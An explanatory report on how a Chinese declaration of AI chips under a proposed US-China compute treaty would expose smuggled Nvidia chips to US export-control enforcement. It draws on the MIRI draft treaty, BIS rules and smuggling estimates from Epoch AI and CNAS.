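# What a Chinese declaration of AI chips would reveal, and how that deters honest reporting

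## What a compute declaration is and which export rules it would meet

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement, under an agreement, of the AI chips it holds and where they are. Researchers who want governments to limit the most powerful AI systems have proposed such declarations as an early step, since neither side could check a limit on computing power without knowing how much the other already has. No agreement in force requires one. A declaration between the United States and China would face a further difficulty, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and an honest Chinese count would include the restricted chips that Chinese organisations have obtained anyway.

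Suppose that a company runs a data centre in western China with 1,000 H100 processors, designed by the US company Nvidia. It bought them in 2024 through a reseller in Southeast Asia, without a US licence for the sale. The US and China then conclude a treaty that caps computing power, and the company receives a form asking for the site, chip type, quantity and serial number. If it reports the chips truthfully, US officials can see that 1,000 controlled processors reached China without a licence, and they may be able to trace the first buyer from the serial numbers. If it omits the chips, the Chinese government will sign a false declaration and breach the treaty from the start.

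### What the form would count

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Developers use thousands of these chips together to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers based on vast amounts of data, and then to run it for users.

AI chips are easier to track than the data and algorithms that also go into an AI system, because chips have to be made, shipped, housed and powered, while anyone with access to data and algorithms can copy them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. Large sites are hard to hide from satellites and thermal cameras, but a satellite cannot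 show how many chips a site holds or whether they come from Nvidia or the Chinese firm Huawei. The parties would need a declaration to learn that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of methods, includes a registry for this purpose, in which owners and data centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator and update the entry at each sale.

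AI chips differ enormously in speed, so a bare count would mean little. Chips are therefore usually counted in H100-equivalents, which measure their computing speed relative to one Nvidia H100. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines the unit using total processing performance (TPP), a measure also used in US export rules. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives its TPP of 15,824. Dividing any other chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its value in H100-equivalents.

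Nvidia made the H20, a slower chip, for Chinese customers. The industry blogger Richard Windsor estimated that it has 14 per cent of the H100's computing throughput, according to Mobile World Live. The operator of a data centre with 1,000 H20s would therefore declare about 140 H100-equivalents.

Large, fast memory also matters a great deal when a finished model answers users' questions, and an H20 has 96 gigabytes against 80 for the H100 model in the draft treaty. The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing capacity, or more chip memory, than 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s would exceed the memory limit, although an operator could link about 114 before reaching the limit on speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, converts chips by their maximum rated speed on 8-bit numbers, but warns that one figure cannot capture their different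 strengths and weaknesses. Two governments would have to agree on one conversion method before they could compare their totals.

### US chip controls since October 2022

US export controls require a licence to send certain chips, tools and know-how to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its rules on AI chips for China have changed so often that whether a sale was legal can depend as much on its date as on the chip model.

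On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links, which it could sell there without a licence for about a year. On 17 October 2023 BIS announced that it would replace the link-speed test with limits on processing performance, both in total and relative to chip size. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under them. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery.

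In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 by writing to Nvidia rather than publishing a new performance threshold. Nvidia (2025) told its shareholders that US officials had informed it on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Diversion, in export control, means sending controlled chips to a destination other than the one stated to the seller or the licensing authority. On 14 April the officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the Commerce Department had also restricted the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. In July Nvidia announced that the US government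 would grant H20 licences.

The largest loosening came that winter. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a faster chip related to the H20, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). BIS issued the rule on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case, subject to a long list of conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP limit is about 1.3 H100-equivalents per chip, the unit a declaration would use.

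The new policy in the January rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips when a dealer ships them to China from a third country, or when one Chinese company passes them to another. The new policy therefore doesn't cover the 1,000 H100s in the example, even though an H100 is below the new performance ceiling and an exporter could apply to ship one from the United States today.

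BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November 2026 to restrict remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres outside China. The law had been unsettled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. This is about 760 H100-equivalents, a modest cluster by current standards. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their operator later starts renting them out in this way. BIS scheduled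 the rule to take effect on publication, which the lawyers expected on 19 November, and is taking comments until January.

### Lawful and unlawful chips in the same rack

US law restricts shipments and sales of Nvidia chips but does not forbid a Chinese company simply to have one. Before the November changes, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), companies needed licences to export chips, to re-export them (ship them from one foreign country to another) and to transfer them within a country. An A100 that a distributor shipped to Shanghai in 2021 for ordinary commercial use broke no chip rule, and the buyer can go on using it. Shipping the same model to the same buyer in 2024 required a licence. If the buyer sold its 2021 chip to another Chinese firm in 2024, that sale was a transfer within China and also required a licence. A rack can therefore hold two identical chips,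 one supplied legally and the other illegally, and the only thing on them that shows the difference is a serial number that somebody can match to an invoice.

Holding the chips can break US rules, though. General Prohibition Ten of BIS's Export Administration Regulations forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service an item covered by the regulations while knowing that it was supplied in violation of them. Nvidia's chips are covered, although a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, because their design and production use US technology. An operator who knew in 2024 that its H100s came without a licence therefore breaks the rules by running them as well as by having bought them. A declaration would prove that the operator held the chips, and probably that it used them. It would not by itself prove that the operator knew about the violation, but it would give a prosecutor the quantity,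 address and serial numbers from which to look for evidence. Penalties range from fines to a ban on buying US goods.

The company breaks no Chinese law by any of this, because no Chinese statute makes it an offence to buy a chip whose sale the US forbade. Since 2021, the Ministry of Commerce has been able to order Chinese firms not to comply with foreign laws that it judges to reach unjustifiably into China's dealings with other countries, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has forbidden organisations to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies. A trader who brings chips into China without declaring them to customs does break Chinese law, but the offence is the failure to declare them.

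A Chinese official drawing up the declaration would thus have no domestic reason to sort the chips into lawful and unlawful ones, but US officials would use the same list to do so.

### The gap the figures would confirm

An American declaration would carry little of this risk, since US companies buy Nvidia's chips at home and need no export licence. They also have far more to declare. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Even if Chinese organisations owned all of the remaining 29 per cent, the five companies would have about 2.4 times as much. The real ratio between the two countries must be much higher, because that 29 per cent also includes the computing power of other American firms, Europe and the Gulf states.

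These are estimates of who owns the chips, not where the chips are. They rest partly on financial reports and analysts' guesses, because chip makers often do not publish exact sales. Chips that changed hands covertly are the hardest to trace. In 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within the past year as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which may overstate the chips' performance in practice. Epoch AI attributed the change to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the H20 restriction.

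Washington could compare a Chinese declaration with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an open database of AI chip imports, updated on 12 November 2026, that uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where the world's chips are. A national total that was far too low would look odd beside such estimates, but a dishonest declaration could leave out many sites of 1,000 H100s each before the total looked wrong.

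### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about counting chips. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that a first round took place shortly before Xi's return visit in September.

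After the September summit in Washington, a White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, in which the United States and China would exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due by November. The two sides also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to notify. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that such talks must not drift towards global governance and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". A chip inventory open to a foreign government is much closer to what he was warning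 against than an incident channel is.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in New York in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, and cautioned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Both sides could exchange these practices without disclosing any chip figures.

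Five days later BIS released the remote access rule, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks mention this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither outlet mentions a session of the dialogue.

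Bessent defended the chip controls in the same interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while they try to build up domestic production. Trump, back in Washington on 20 November, said that he wanted only older chips to go to China and could accept sending none.

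Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement is a change of tone for Trump, who had until then argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But it doesn't commit either country to limit its computing power or report how much it has. The two presidents may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

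## The chip register in proposed US-China agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is one of the few proposals to limit AI that drafts the declaration itself. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The proposed treaty would forbid every party to develop such a system. Since nobody can reliably predict how capable a new model will be before training it, the treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

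The limit works only if both sides know where the chips are. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned amount in under twelve days, so a data centre like the one in western China with 1,000 unlicensed H100s could break the treaty on its own. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. A staff agency under the council, the Coalition Technical Body, would receive the declarations.

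Article V requires each party to submit a register of its clusters above the 16-H100 threshold within 120 days after the treaty takes effect. For each cluster, the register must state the location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the interconnects (the links that carry data between chips). Each party must update its register at least every 90 days. Parties must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips within the country or abroad, and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency has certified its destruction.

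MIRI's researchers, in an appendix on finding chips, are less optimistic about the timetable. They expect authorities to identify clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 within ten days, but they allow two years for the smallest, between 16 and 100. A first Chinese register would therefore probably miss some clusters even if every official were honest, and Washington could not easily tell whether an omission was accidental or deliberate.

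### What each field gives away

Suppose that the company with the 1,000 H100s fills in the form truthfully. Its entry, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Data hall 3, at a street address in an industrial park in western China |
| Type | Nvidia H100 |
| Quantity | 1,000 chips, in 125 servers of eight |
| Serial numbers | 1,000 numbers, one of them ending in 0417 |
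| Interconnects | Network cards and switches running at 400 gigabits a second |

For some models, the type alone shows that the chips needed a licence. Nvidia was only beginning to ship the H100 when BIS brought in its controls in October 2022, so almost any H100 in China required one. A declared Blackwell chip, from Nvidia's next generation, would be just as clear, because the H200 is the most advanced chip that Washington licenses for China. Chinese companies could buy the A100, H800 and H20 without a chip licence until the rules on each one changed, so for these models officials would also need the date of sale, which they can find through the serial number.

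The MIRI draft proposes to check registers against sales records from the previous few years. Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei would supply the records, along with distributors and server manufacturers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. If the records list serial numbers, US officials could trace the chip ending in 0417. Nvidia's records might show that it shipped the chip to a server manufacturer in February 2024. The manufacturer's records might show that it sold the chip in an eight-chip server that April to a cloud company in Southeast Asia, which named its own data centre as the destination. But the register lists the chip in western China, so somebody moved it there without a licence.

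Investigators would start with the cloud company, the first buyer outside the usual supply chain. Its invoices, bank transfers or shipping papers might show that it passed all 125 servers to a reseller in the same city, and that the Chinese company paid the reseller. The reseller arranged the diversion, but its name appears neither in the register nor in Nvidia's books. Investigators would need the cloud company's papers to identify the reseller, and might not be able to if the cloud company had shut down or destroyed its papers.

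They could also work forwards from the same sale. If the cloud company bought 3,000 H100s that year and the Chinese register accounts for 1,000 of them, the other 2,000 may be in Southeast Asia, where the company said it would install them, or in a Chinese data centre whose owner did not declare them. An honest entry can therefore expose a supplier's other customers, who may have more to lose than the company that declared its chips.

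A government that wanted to protect the supplier could cite the words "where available" to justify leaving out the serial numbers. An inspection would disprove this excuse, because anyone with access to a server can read an H100's serial number using Nvidia's software.

The address reveals the holder, through company registrations, electricity contracts or a sign on the gate. It can also show that an old sale was illegal. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. An A100 that arrived in 2021 would look lawful from its model and sale date, but not if the address belonged to a laboratory already on the list at the time.

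For the largest clusters, the quantity may identify the holder even without an address. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the two data centres that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built for roughly $180 million. At the time, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips. The quantity also indicates how much the chips cost. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million, and investigators could look for payments of that size.

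Declaring chip locations would put China at risk even if every chip were legal, because it would give the United States a list of sites to attack. According to the draft's commentary on Article V, chips in known facilities are easier to disable if a party persists in breaking the agreement. Article XII allows cyber operations and military action against AI hardware as a last resort.

The interconnects show what a cluster can be used for, because training a model across many chips takes much faster links than answering users' questions with a finished one. This matters most for chips that looked harmless when they were sold. An entry listing 5,000 H20s on a fast network would support the fear that led US officials to restrict the chip, which was that it would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The network cards and switches also have their own makers and serial numbers, so they could help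 trace the same reseller if the chips can't be traced.

### What the updates add

A single register shows how many chips a site holds, and comparing two shows how that number has changed. Suppose three successive quarterly registers list 1,000, 1,600 and 2,200 H100s at a site. US officials would learn that about 600 chips are arriving every quarter and that the supply route is still open. They could compare the new serial numbers with recent sales and look for the chips' first buyer while that company is still in business.

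The rule on notice makes later deliveries riskier to report than the original purchase. An operator that smuggled its chips in 2024 broke US rules before the treaty existed. If it buys more from the same reseller after the treaty takes effect, the delivery also breaks Article V, unless the parties gave notice and the agency approved it. The operator would have to stop buying or leave the new chips out of the next update. Leaving them out is dangerous once inspectors have seen the site, so the operator might prefer to install them at an unregistered site.

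Certificates of destruction would show how quickly the stock wears out. If few chips leave the register, the operator is probably finding spare parts and technicians. Under General Prohibition Ten, servicing a chip can be a violation, just as buying one can.

### Checking the register against sales records

MIRI estimates in its appendix that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but gives no calculation for this range. The median estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, was around 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone.

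Such a wide range is little use for exposing a false declaration. If smugglers had brought in 900,000 H100s and China declared 150,000 of them, the declared figure would still fall within MIRI's estimate. Officials can test a declaration better by using serial numbers and sales records to look for particular chips that left the factory but appear on no register. Washington would also learn from this comparison which suppliers broke US export rules, even if it had no interest in punishing them.

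The US could check China's register more thoroughly than China could check the American one. Under the MIRI draft, each country's own authorities would see complete sales records, while international inspectors might check only samples. Nvidia is a US company, so US officials could compare every Nvidia serial number in the Chinese register with the company's full sales records. Chinese inspectors checking the American register might get only a sample of those records.

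Most of the draft's measures against smuggled chips would help authorities find hidden chips. Governments would monitor repair shops, smuggling networks and informal resellers. Police could pose as chip buyers or sellers and share what they learn with the international verifiers. From the first day, chips could receive performance and security updates only with software that reports their location, although MIRI accepts that owners could decline the updates.

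The draft offers less to an owner who would rather come forward. Governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep using them in a monitored facility with subsidised electricity. MIRI rates these programmes as very useful for clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or fewer and somewhat useful at 1,000. They would compensate the owner for the loss or inconvenience but would not change its position under US law. If the Chinese government bought smuggled chips, it would become their holder, and the register would show a breach by the state instead of by a company.

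### The missing protection for declared chips

None of the draft's fifteen articles prohibits a government from using the register as evidence in an export-control case, though several clauses address related issues.

Article X requires the agency to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. This would help keep a Chinese company's information from its competitors, but not from BIS, because the same article requires the agency to pass everything it receives, including the registers and their serial numbers, to the US and Chinese governments without filtering or withholding anything.

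Under Article X, the registers are shared to support the two countries' own efforts to verify compliance. A Chinese lawyer could argue that this rules out other uses, but the text does not state that. After a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, Article X allows inspectors to pass on only information pertinent to the agreement, but it has no equivalent rule for registers.

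Whistleblowers have much stronger protection. Article X covers people, including suppliers, who report concealed chips or false declarations. Parties must prevent retaliation against them, including civil and criminal action, and offer them asylum. A reseller who revealed a hidden cluster could claim this protection, although a US court might decide that prosecuting the original sale was not retaliation. An operator who declared the same chips on the official form would have no such claim.

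Article VI gives sales of AI chips between parties a presumption of approval, but it covers only sales made after the treaty takes effect, so it would not legalise chips acquired earlier. The approval would come from the treaty's agency, and a US exporter would still need a licence from BIS unless Washington changed its own rules. The draft also relies on export controls against countries outside the agreement, and it lists mapping chip-smuggling routes among the steps governments could take today.

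China could resist the treaty's own penalties more easily than US export-control cases. The Executive Council can call for sanctions on a party that violates the agreement, but it decides by consensus, so China could block such a decision. US officials would not need a council vote to bring an export-control case against a Chinese company or its supplier.

This omission may matter less in the situation MIRI assumes, where leaders on both sides see superintelligence as a threat to everyone. A US president who believed that would have good reason not to endanger the treaty over chips sold years earlier. MIRI also presents the text as an illustration and leaves many details to annexes, where negotiators could add a protection. But the register is due after only 120 days, when neither side has much experience of how the other behaves. A company deciding whether to declare its chips would have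 to trust the US to hold back when no clause requires it to.

The treaties that MIRI cites as precedents give little guidance here. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty included inventories of the parties' capital ships, and the 1991 START I treaty came with a classified exchange of the locations of strategic arms. Those lists disclosed military strength, but the ships and missiles on them had not been smuggled from the other side.

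### Smaller declarations in the earlier stages

MIRI's researchers do not expect governments to begin with the full register. Another appendix describes a hypothetical path to the treaty, which they do not present as a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China track their AI hardware and research and make "limited declarations" of the results. In the second, they exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have above agreed thresholds. The full register would come in the fourth stage, when the treaty takes effect.

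The difference is large for the company with 1,000 H100s. A first-stage declaration might consist of a national total, in which the company's chips could not be distinguished. In the second stage, its site might not be listed unless it ran one of the systems in question. If the site were listed, the disclosure might give a city and a capacity of 1,000 H100-equivalents. That could be 1,000 smuggled H100s or, by the draft's measure of speed, about 6,700 H20s bought legally before April 2025.

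The "hardware" item in the second stage could remove this ambiguity, depending on how the two governments word the form. If it requires the exact chip model, the company would have to write H100, making the need for a licence plain. If "Nvidia processors" were enough, US officials would learn little. Either way, they would have no serial numbers to trace the reseller, and annual reports would make it harder to separate smuggled chips from H200s arriving under licence.

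A declaration of only a total or a capacity figure would let the United States check much less, because it could not match the figure with individual sales to find out which chips were missing. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A company with 1,000 H100s could stay out of the early declarations and have a reasonable chance of escaping notice.

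### Plan A and its 98.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI, published a different proposal in July 2026. In its detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls its recommended course Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI development, so neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners to get ahead.

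Under Plan A, a joint US-Chinese regime would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips through audited sites called "whitesites", according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the plan mainly concerns specialised chips such as the H100, so people would not have to register ordinary phones and laptops.

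Whether China could meet the 98.5 per cent target without declaring its smuggled chips depends on how many there are and when the count takes place. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing power at about 15 million H100-equivalents, so the target would allow about 225,000 to go undeclared. If the lower end of MIRI's range is right, China could leave out all 100,000 smuggled H100s and the regime would still reach its target. A million smuggled H100s would be almost 7 per cent of the world's total, far above that limit.

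Smuggled chips' share of the world total will fall as manufacturers build more and faster chips. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal began, even a million smuggled H100s would be only 1 per cent. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI do not think this lets the parties overlook old purchases, because in their view the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as on their share of the total. A million H100s could train the same model however many chips were running elsewhere.

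In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that such a regime could work without trust, as its supporters hope. He notes that the parties would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations and trust each other not to exploit inspections for intelligence. Beijing would see the use of its declaration to pursue smugglers as a similar breach of trust, even if every step were legal in the United States. Friedman adds that, by the project's own account, many of the monitoring systems do not yet exist. The summary of Plan A estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. A deal made before then would depend even more on what each side chose to declare.

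### Verification with less disclosure

Much of the research on AI treaties is about whether each side could catch the other cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It starts from the premise that an agreement may be politically feasible only if states can tell whether others are complying. Serial numbers and exact addresses would make a register of restricted chips easy to check, but China would have the most reason to withhold those details.

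*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier survey that Scher also co-wrote, describes two ways to establish where chips are initially. Owners can report them and let inspectors visit, or monitors can record new chips as they leave the factory. Under the second method, future buyers would not have to admit anything, because the record would exist before the sale. But that method cannot locate H100s that left the factory years ago and changed hands covertly. To find those, inspectors would need the owner's report or another lead, such as an informant.

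The survey also describes a method that could place a chip in a general area without disclosing the building. The chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the time each reply takes shows roughly how far away the chip is. The method would need new chips or a second processor attached to old ones, with better protection against tampering than today's chips have. Whoever fitted the second processor to a smuggled H100 would still see what kind of chip it was.

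The survey's discussion of smuggling focuses mainly on chips being smuggled out of a monitoring system once it exists. It also describes export controls as useful because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so the cooperation of fewer governments matters. But those controls also give a Chinese company that already has restricted chips a reason not to report them.

A treaty that limited training would also require evidence of what the chips were doing. In the survey's version, compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips do and verifiers rerun a sample of the work to check the record. The operator then has to show that its chips had too few hours left over for a forbidden training run. For an operator with smuggled H100s, this record would reveal more than the register, because knowingly running the chips also breaks US rules and the record would cover every day the operator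 ran them.

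## Smuggled Nvidia chips

The company with 1,000 H100s in western China is hypothetical, but Nvidia accepts that smugglers supply real companies like it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Smugglers and their customers have good reason to hide the trade, so researchers use the known cases to estimate how many went undetected.

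### How outsiders estimate the stock

Later estimates build on one from CNAS, which put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks random values for the uncertain quantities and calculates the total, producing a range of possible totals. They simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad as a front, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip makers, and forward some of them to China. The researchers based the number of fronts and the size of orders on reported cases where they could, but such data were scarce.

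CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 processors and single-card listings around 400. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and two sellers can advertise the same ones.

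Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the upper end would be most of it. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain outside China and then find a buyer inside China, so the paper models the two steps separately.

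The diversion model estimates how many chips left the supply chain. Epoch AI's researchers collected allegations from indictments and press investigations during 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. For the largest criminal case, they counted between half and all of the servers. For Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that has attracted press and government scrutiny, they counted between zero and 50,000 chips.

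They also had to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that journalists and investigators had probably noticed about 25 per cent of all smuggling, but that the share could be as low as 10 per cent or as high as 80 per cent. They had no direct evidence for this rate, so they looked at detection rates for other offences, such as tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent).

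Much of the width of the range comes from the assumed detection rate. The diversion model's median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, which at a detection rate of 25 per cent means that investigators or journalists have noticed roughly 130,000. The same indictments and newspaper articles would be consistent with a total of 1.3 million if only 10 per cent had been noticed, or about 160,000 if 80 per cent had.

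Epoch AI's resale model follows CNAS in multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million. These extremes are unlikely to coincide, so the model's range is narrower, though still wide. Epoch AI allows for much larger sales by single dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20 and the *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of restricted chips had entered China. It also raises the total by about a fifth to include chips that Chinese buyers bring in without a dealer. The resulting median is about 700,000 chips.

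Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their results, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging narrows the range, because a very high draw from one model rarely coincides with a very high draw from the other. The narrower range is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but the models share some evidence. The researchers say they cannot tell how many of the chips on sale in the *Financial Times* investigation came from the same servers that US prosecutors later described. Other estimates offer less independent support than they seem to, because the resale model draws heavily on CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, whose cumulative median was 452,000, started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

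Epoch AI's yearly figures also show that smuggled chips have become faster. It estimates that the number of chips smuggled into China rose by about two thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while the chips' combined computing power tripled. By 2025 around half of the chips were Blackwells, and Epoch AI counts one B200, a Blackwell model, as about 2.5 H100s.

Nvidia gives a far lower figure. A spokesperson said less than 0.5 per cent of its products had been diverted to China, according to TecnoAndroid's *Chip Nvidia in Cina*. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power from all manufacturers, which would be a larger share of Nvidia's alone. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, because Nvidia also sells graphics cards for gamers, and diverted AI chips would be a smaller share of all its products than of its AI chips.

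### Traces in trade and procurement records

Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total. They went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

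The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips, so C4ADS found roughly 500 in all, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS counted only chips the documents mention explicitly, and its procurement search covered just over six months, so it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. But unlike the simulations, the records connect particular chips to particular Chinese buyers. Public institutions have to publish some of their purchases, but a private company like the one in the example does not, so its chips would be unlikely to turn up in such a search.

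### The criminal cases

Prosecutors describe a similar arrangement in most of the cases. A company in a country that needs no US licence orders the servers and is listed as their final user, and somebody then sends them on to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that it would require a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

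The largest case involves servers from a US manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged the manufacturer's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The prosecutors allege that the three directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

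The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought, although news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China, but the only figure they give for those is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025.

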